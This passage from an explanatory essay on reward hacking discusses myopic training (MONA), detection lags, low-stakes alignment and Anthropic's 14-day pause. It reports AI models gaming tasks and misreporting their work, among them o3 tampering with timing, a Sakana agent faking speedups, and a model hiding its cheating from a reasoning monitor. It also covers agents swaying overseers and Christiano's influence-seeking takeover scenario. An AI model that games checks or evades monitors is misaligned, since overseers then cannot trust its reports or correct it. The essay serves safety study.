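A compromise is to count rewards a few steps ahead and rely on approval for effects beyond that. In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon generally improved performance but also made the exploit more common. A longer horizon also helped when the approval was inaccurate, and even when the approval was very noisy, the agent did well without cheating at some horizon. But the researchers could find that horizon because they knew what the exploit looked like.

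Developers also have to decide what counts as one step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. If an agent takes 2,000 actions, treating each as a step requires 2,000 judgements. Grouping them into steps of 100 actions requires only 20, but then a whole exploit may fit inside one step, where MONA can't prevent it.

### A designer can't simply declare the horizon

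Training may also produce an agent that looks further ahead than its designer intended. Krueger and colleagues tested this in 2020 with a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the agent's score by 0.5 points now and raises it by 1 point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, which makes the training method ignore later rewards, so the agent should always defect.

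Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when they earn more reward, learned to defect. With Q-learning, another standard method, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. Q-learning estimates the average reward for each action. Because the agent usually repeats its last action, it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which gives 0 points, or defects after defecting, which gives −0.5. Its estimate for cooperation can therefore be about as high as its estimate for defection, even though defecting always gives more immediate reward.

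Agents also learned to cooperate under population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best. Each agent's own training did not account for the future, but agents that had cooperated earlier tended to have higher scores when the program selected which ones to copy. The effect was stronger with larger populations and more frequent selection.

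In this game, giving up reward now for more later is harmless. Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices could change users' interests and drive some users away. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but also made it change the users more and faster. The researchers built these effects into the simulation, so it shows that selection can favour changing users but doesn't measure how much real recommenders change them.

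The same thing could happen with MONA. Suppose a company trains 20 agents one step at a time, puts them to work for three months and keeps the most profitable one. If it repeats this, it is selecting for three-month results, whatever horizon it chose for training. Carlsmith notes that this selection may exert much weaker pressure than training itself, depending on the details.

Krueger and colleagues proposed moving agents between copies of the environment, so that when one agent makes a sacrifice, a different agent benefits. This nearly eliminated cooperation in most versions of the game, although cooperation still reached 20 percent in one setting with ten agents. The method did not work well for the simulated recommender. A developer who wants an agent with a short horizon should therefore test whether it has one, for example by offering it a small sacrifice now for a larger reward later.

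An agent may come to pursue later effects even if training never rewards them directly, as in Carlsmith's case of a supervisor who rewards actions for their predicted effects. In their blog post on *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also acknowledge that an agent might take a single step that commits its later self to a plan of its own, although the training gives it no incentive to.

### When the agent can sway its overseer

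MONA depends on the overseer's forecasts, and the shopping chatbot showed how training can reward a model for making an evaluator's forecast too optimistic. Farquhar and colleagues recognise this problem. Their analysis shows that a MONA agent has no incentive to influence future rewards but does have an incentive to influence its current approval, for example by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. Letting the agent explain its actions helps the overseer understand them, but also gives the agent more opportunity to mislead.

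How much this matters depends partly on whether mistakes become visible. One reply in the discussion below the blog post describes an agent booking a restaurant table whose overseer wrongly approves a click on the menu. The overseer sees the wrong page and can approve going back, so the mistake does little harm. If the overseer wrongly approves switching off a safety check, the next screen doesn't show the mistake. The risk is also greater when the overseer gets most of their information from the agent.

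Farquhar and colleagues reply that single steps are easier to judge than long plans and give an agent fewer ways to tamper with the evidence. They expect exploits within one step to be mostly useless behaviour and less dangerous than long schemes. They recommend keeping steps small and combining MONA with methods that help people evaluate work they couldn't judge alone. This answer is reasonable for elaborate schemes but less reassuring about delayed harm, because an agent can switch off a check in one action or advise someone to leave a job in one message, and the effects of either can last for years.

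They also argue that showing the overseer the outcome could be worse. In another version of the loan experiment, approval depended on what a frozen model decided after reading the agent's summary. The agent learned to word its summaries so that the frozen model's decisions depended on nationality, and the exploit returned even though the agent was still trained to optimize only one step ahead. A prediction market, in which people bet on the result, could have the same flaw. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high score without telling the overseer why.

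Simulated hindsight made the shopping chatbot more honest because the chatbot's exploit was to mislead a customer within one conversation, and the simulated outcome exposed it. In the loan task, the outcome was itself a flawed score, so seeing it made the exploit look like good work. Hindsight is therefore more useful when the outcome shows what people want to know, such as whether a television has the promised feature. Foresight is safer when the agent can manipulate the outcome measure, provided the overseer understands each step well enough to predict its effects.

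Overseers could improve by studying how past decisions turned out. If engineers learn that disabling checks caused failures, they can reject similar steps in future. But if they start approving whatever preceded high profits, late results will influence training again, and an agent can benefit from any trick that raises reported profit. Asking overseers to explain why a step should work before approving it would limit this problem, but they would also reject some good ideas that nobody yet understands.

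## Will exploits by more capable AI still be caught in time?

Overseers who judge each step in advance will fail to foresee some harm, and surrogates and simulated outcomes will miss some too. People will have to find the remaining exploits after the fact. A pessimistic argument holds that they will increasingly find them too late:

1. More capable systems get longer tasks with effects in the real world.
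2. More of the harm from their exploits then occurs after the score is final.
3. Detection lags grow, while developers build and replace systems faster.
4. Exploits therefore spread widely before anyone repairs them.

Two essays supply most of this argument, although neither sets it out in these steps.

### Problems that trial and error can't fix

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argues that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. But no quick experiment can show whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning can search a huge number of strategies, so Christiano expects it to make measurable goals much easier to reach, while goals that can't be measured quickly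 stay hard.

He thinks people will cope for a while by recognising problems, choosing better proxies and banning the worst abuses. For example, if a police force used AI to reduce complaints and it began suppressing them, a government could survey the public about crime instead. Eventually, the system may become too complex for people to repair through reasoning alone. They would then have to find repairs by trial and error, again guided by something easy to measure, and there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

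Christiano was describing what failure would look like, not predicting that it would happen. In September of the same year, *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019) introduced him as relatively hopeful that the arrival of advanced AI would go well.

Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that most of the danger from AI lies in situations where this process fails, because people will probably fix the serious problems if it works. Sudden jumps in capability and AI systems that deceive their developers are two well-known reasons it might fail, but Wentworth concentrates on more ordinary ones.

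Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the programs fail silently instead. He thinks that training on human ratings has the same effect, because it removes the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they overlook. People may also not know what to look for. An AI might design a cheap fusion generator that works exactly as requested, and people might not think to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb.

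Wentworth's example of slow feedback is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly. Laboratory tests of the fuel could not reveal the harm, which people discovered only after a large population had used it for decades.

He considers the objection that organisations have always hidden problems and humanity has survived. He replies that twentieth-century people had few means of wiping themselves out. If so, the danger depends on both how long a problem stays hidden and how much damage it can do in that time.

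### The low-stakes condition

Christiano (2021) had already tried to define that amount of damage in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain it. If the AI starts to behave badly, retraining corrects it before it has done much harm, so developers don't have to anticipate every mistake.

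In the formal version, T is the number of decisions the AI makes, and ρ is the largest difference that any one decision can make to the outcome if all later decisions are good. The latency, k, is the number of decisions the AI makes before developers can train it on the results of an earlier one. The goal is to limit the total loss, compared with an AI that does what people want, to something proportional to

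ρ × k × √T

With a hundred times as many decisions, this limit is only ten times as high, so the average loss per decision shrinks as the AI keeps learning. Christiano notes that the limit is meaningful only if ρk, the damage AI can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

His argument starts by assuming that training can give every decision its true value. He grants that this is impossible when nobody learns for years which decision was best, and settles for an AI that does as well as people could expect from what they know at the time. Developers then depend on forecasts. If the forecasts miss an exploit, developers have to wait for the harm, and that wait has to count towards the latency too:

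damage before correction ≤ ρ × decisions per day × (detection lag + days to retrain)

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 software changes a day, each of which could do at most £50 of damage. If the company takes 10 days to notice and correct an exploit, the damage is at most £5 million. If it takes 200 days, the damage could reach £100 million. A company with ten times as many agents would have to correct the exploit within 20 days to keep the damage within £100 million.

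The dispute then depends on how fast people correct mistakes compared with how fast the consequences of AI decisions add up. If the number of decisions doubles every six months, the time to correction has to halve every six months to keep the damage constant. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar comparison in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), where he argues for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

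Fast correction helps only if developers correct towards the right goal. Each decision about which post to show on Facebook was trivial, and the company could adjust its ranking system whenever it liked, but the system kept rewarding arguments because engagement remained the goal. Christiano makes the same point about the world as a whole, arguing that even if every big change had to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, things could get steadily worse if people didn't understand the pieces.

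A reader who later commented on his post was more optimistic, arguing that existing techniques have mostly solved the low-stakes problem. Facebook's history doesn't quite refute this, because the company found a problem through its own surveys within months, but its managers limited the correction.

### Why people might keep up

Developers already see many reward exploits, so researchers have many cases to study. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) collects examples and argues that researchers should get better feedback here than in many other areas of alignment research. METR, for instance, found that OpenAI's o3 model tried to cheat in 1 to 2 percent of its task attempts. In one case, the model was supposed to speed up a program but tampered with the time measurement instead. A researcher can try a remedy on a case like this and soon find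 out whether it works.

Such exploits make models less useful and hold back further reinforcement learning, so companies also have a commercial reason to fix them. A customer who discovers that a coding agent has faked its results may stop paying for it. Facebook had a weaker incentive, because users who got into arguments stayed on the site.

Large numbers of users can expose a fault that a developer has missed, as they did within three days of OpenAI's flattering update. Outsiders also caught an exploit by a Sakana AI agent meant to speed up programs that run on graphics chips. One of the agent's programs did no calculation and instead reused memory in which the original program had left the correct answer. Sakana had not noticed this, and independent researchers found it only after the company released the agent and its programs.

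AI can speed up the search for faults too. Claude has already reviewed millions of Anthropic's transcripts, and simulated purchases made a shopping chatbot more honest. More capable models should be able to review more work and simulate longer consequences, so faults could be found sooner even as the amount of work grows. Researchers can also often study a slow problem in a faster setting. The MONA paper, for example, used small invented tasks to study multi-step exploits without waiting for a deployed agent to cheat.

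The world may also adopt AI slowly enough to learn from its mistakes, as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect organisations to change how they work much more slowly than AI improves. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. They also expect adoption to be slowest where errors are most dangerous. Hospitals and power companies that introduce AI gradually would have time to notice a fault that appears late, before everyone depended on the same system. The argument is weaker for chatbots, since ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users in under three years. It hardly applies to AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it.

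Mowshowitz (2026), a critic of Anthropic's strategy, accepts part of the optimistic case in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, except for economic and social effects. Those effects are also among the slowest to measure.

### What evidence would settle each step?

The best-supported claim is that people are giving AI systems longer, real-world tasks. METR's measurements show that the length of software tasks models can complete is growing rapidly, and agents already act on live websites. A long slowdown in that growth would count against the claim, as would evidence that companies usually split long jobs into short pieces and check each one before the agent continues.

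Longer tasks don't necessarily lead to more harm after scoring, because a longer episode can include more of the harm. SWE-Maintain also found that wider tests could have revealed most of the later trouble on the first day. Researchers could study the effect of task length by running every available check on the day an agent finishes each task, then following the work for a year. Evidence that longer tasks caused more harm that the first-day checks had missed would support the pessimists. None of the coding studies described earlier did this.

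Detection lags are best judged against the time between new models. Anthropic took about seven months to find one case of unauthorised access, and it released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after the previous model. At that pace, a company could release two newer models before it found a similar fault.

Known cases leave out undiscovered exploits, so a better way to see whether lags are growing would be to plant exploits in agents' work and measure how long reviewers take to find them. If reviewers took a month to find half of them this year and only a week next year, despite checking more work, that would be good evidence for the optimists. The test would be more convincing if it included kinds of exploit the reviewers had never seen.

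Automatic review has had mixed results so far. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and another model can read it for signs of cheating. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, OpenAI found this caught many exploits, while Anthropic found it missed many. The exploits in Anthropic's tests may have been so simple that the model didn't need to reason about them in writing. OpenAI also tried penalising a model when its written reasoning revealed cheating. The model stopped mentioning the cheating but cheated only slightly less.

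Whether exploits spread before anyone repairs them depends partly on whether a repair also removes exploits that developers haven't noticed. The same essay proposes an experiment with two reviewing models, one more capable than the other. Researchers would train a system to avoid the exploits that both reviewers can detect, then count the ones that only the more capable reviewer detects. If these hidden exploits became rarer, fixing visible exploits would offer some protection against them. If they became more common, Wentworth's concern would be justified, and a model's good record on known tests would be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The essay cites some evidence that training against easy exploits isn't enough.

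### Harm that can't be undone

Some exploits cause damage that can be repaired even when it is discovered late. If an agent disables a safety check and the database fills with corrupted records, engineers can switch the check back on and restore a backup. The repair takes more work the longer they take to notice, and halving that delay might roughly halve the damage. But if an agent publishes a patient's medical records, the harm is irreversible even if someone notices within a minute, and faster detection can only prevent it from happening again.

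Delay can also make a repairable fault permanent. A company that deletes its backups after 90 days can't restore records that an agent corrupted six months ago. A business that has dismissed everyone who knew how to do a job by hand can't quickly stop using the AI that replaced them.

Dependence of this kind is central to the more sudden failure that Christiano described in 2019. Some AI systems might seek influence and behave well only as long as bad behaviour would reduce their influence. Once people relied on so many automated systems that they could not recover if those systems failed together, that reason to behave well would disappear. Christiano thought the failure would most likely happen during a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack. He also warned that people who fix small failures promptly may never experience a medium-sized one that alerts them to the danger.

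If he is right, a long series of successful repairs would be little evidence of safety. But his scenario requires AI systems that adjust their behaviour to what people can still undo, and reward exploits can occur without that ability. For ordinary exploits, developers can reduce the risk of irreversible harm by requiring a person's approval before an agent publishes or permanently deletes anything.

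### What could a two-week wait reveal?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), Amodei calls the wait an experiment and "a first small step towards a speed limit". Its stated purpose is therefore to slow recursive self-improvement rather than to watch for delayed harm.

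Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had recently said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* that METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

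Amodei suggests that a law should start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a government agency extend it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate how much waits would delay automation. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate, because even over six generations of models it adds up to only 84 days.

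The wait could also help to reveal faults if people examined the model in the meantime. Suppose they do, and a fault is equally likely to come to light on any day until someone finds it. If half of all such faults come to light within m days, a wait of w days reveals this share of them:

1 − 2^(−w/m)

| Time in which half of the faults come to light | Revealed in 14 days | Revealed in 60 days | Revealed in 90 days |
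|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 75% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 month | 28% | 75% | 88% |
| 6 months | 5% | 21% | 29% |
| 2 years | 1% | 6% | 8% |

Two weeks could be enough to notice a fault that shows in a single reply, such as flattery, if enough people use the model. Wider tests and simulated outcomes could reveal some other faults before they do harm. Reviewing transcripts promptly could have caught the false police tip.

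Anthropic's separate decision to delay training its next model suggests that extra time is useful when staff spend it searching. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company move people into security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those faults already existed and could be found by inspection, but a user's dependence on a chatbot may grow over many months, which no inspection in the first two weeks can directly observe. In banking, about 30 percent of the bad results in the UK regulators' data took more than four years to emerge, so even 90 days would be short for decisions of that kind.

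The 14-day wait also can't reveal mistakes that the model makes in real capabilities research, because the model doesn't start that work until the wait is over. Suppose that on day 15 it writes a program to select training text for its successor, and the program wrongly discards most warnings about drug interactions. The successor could take months to train, and its users might take even longer to notice its bad advice. Anthropic could use the 14 days to have the model do trial research in isolation, then check the results. That might catch the faulty program, but not a flaw that appears only in a full-size successor.
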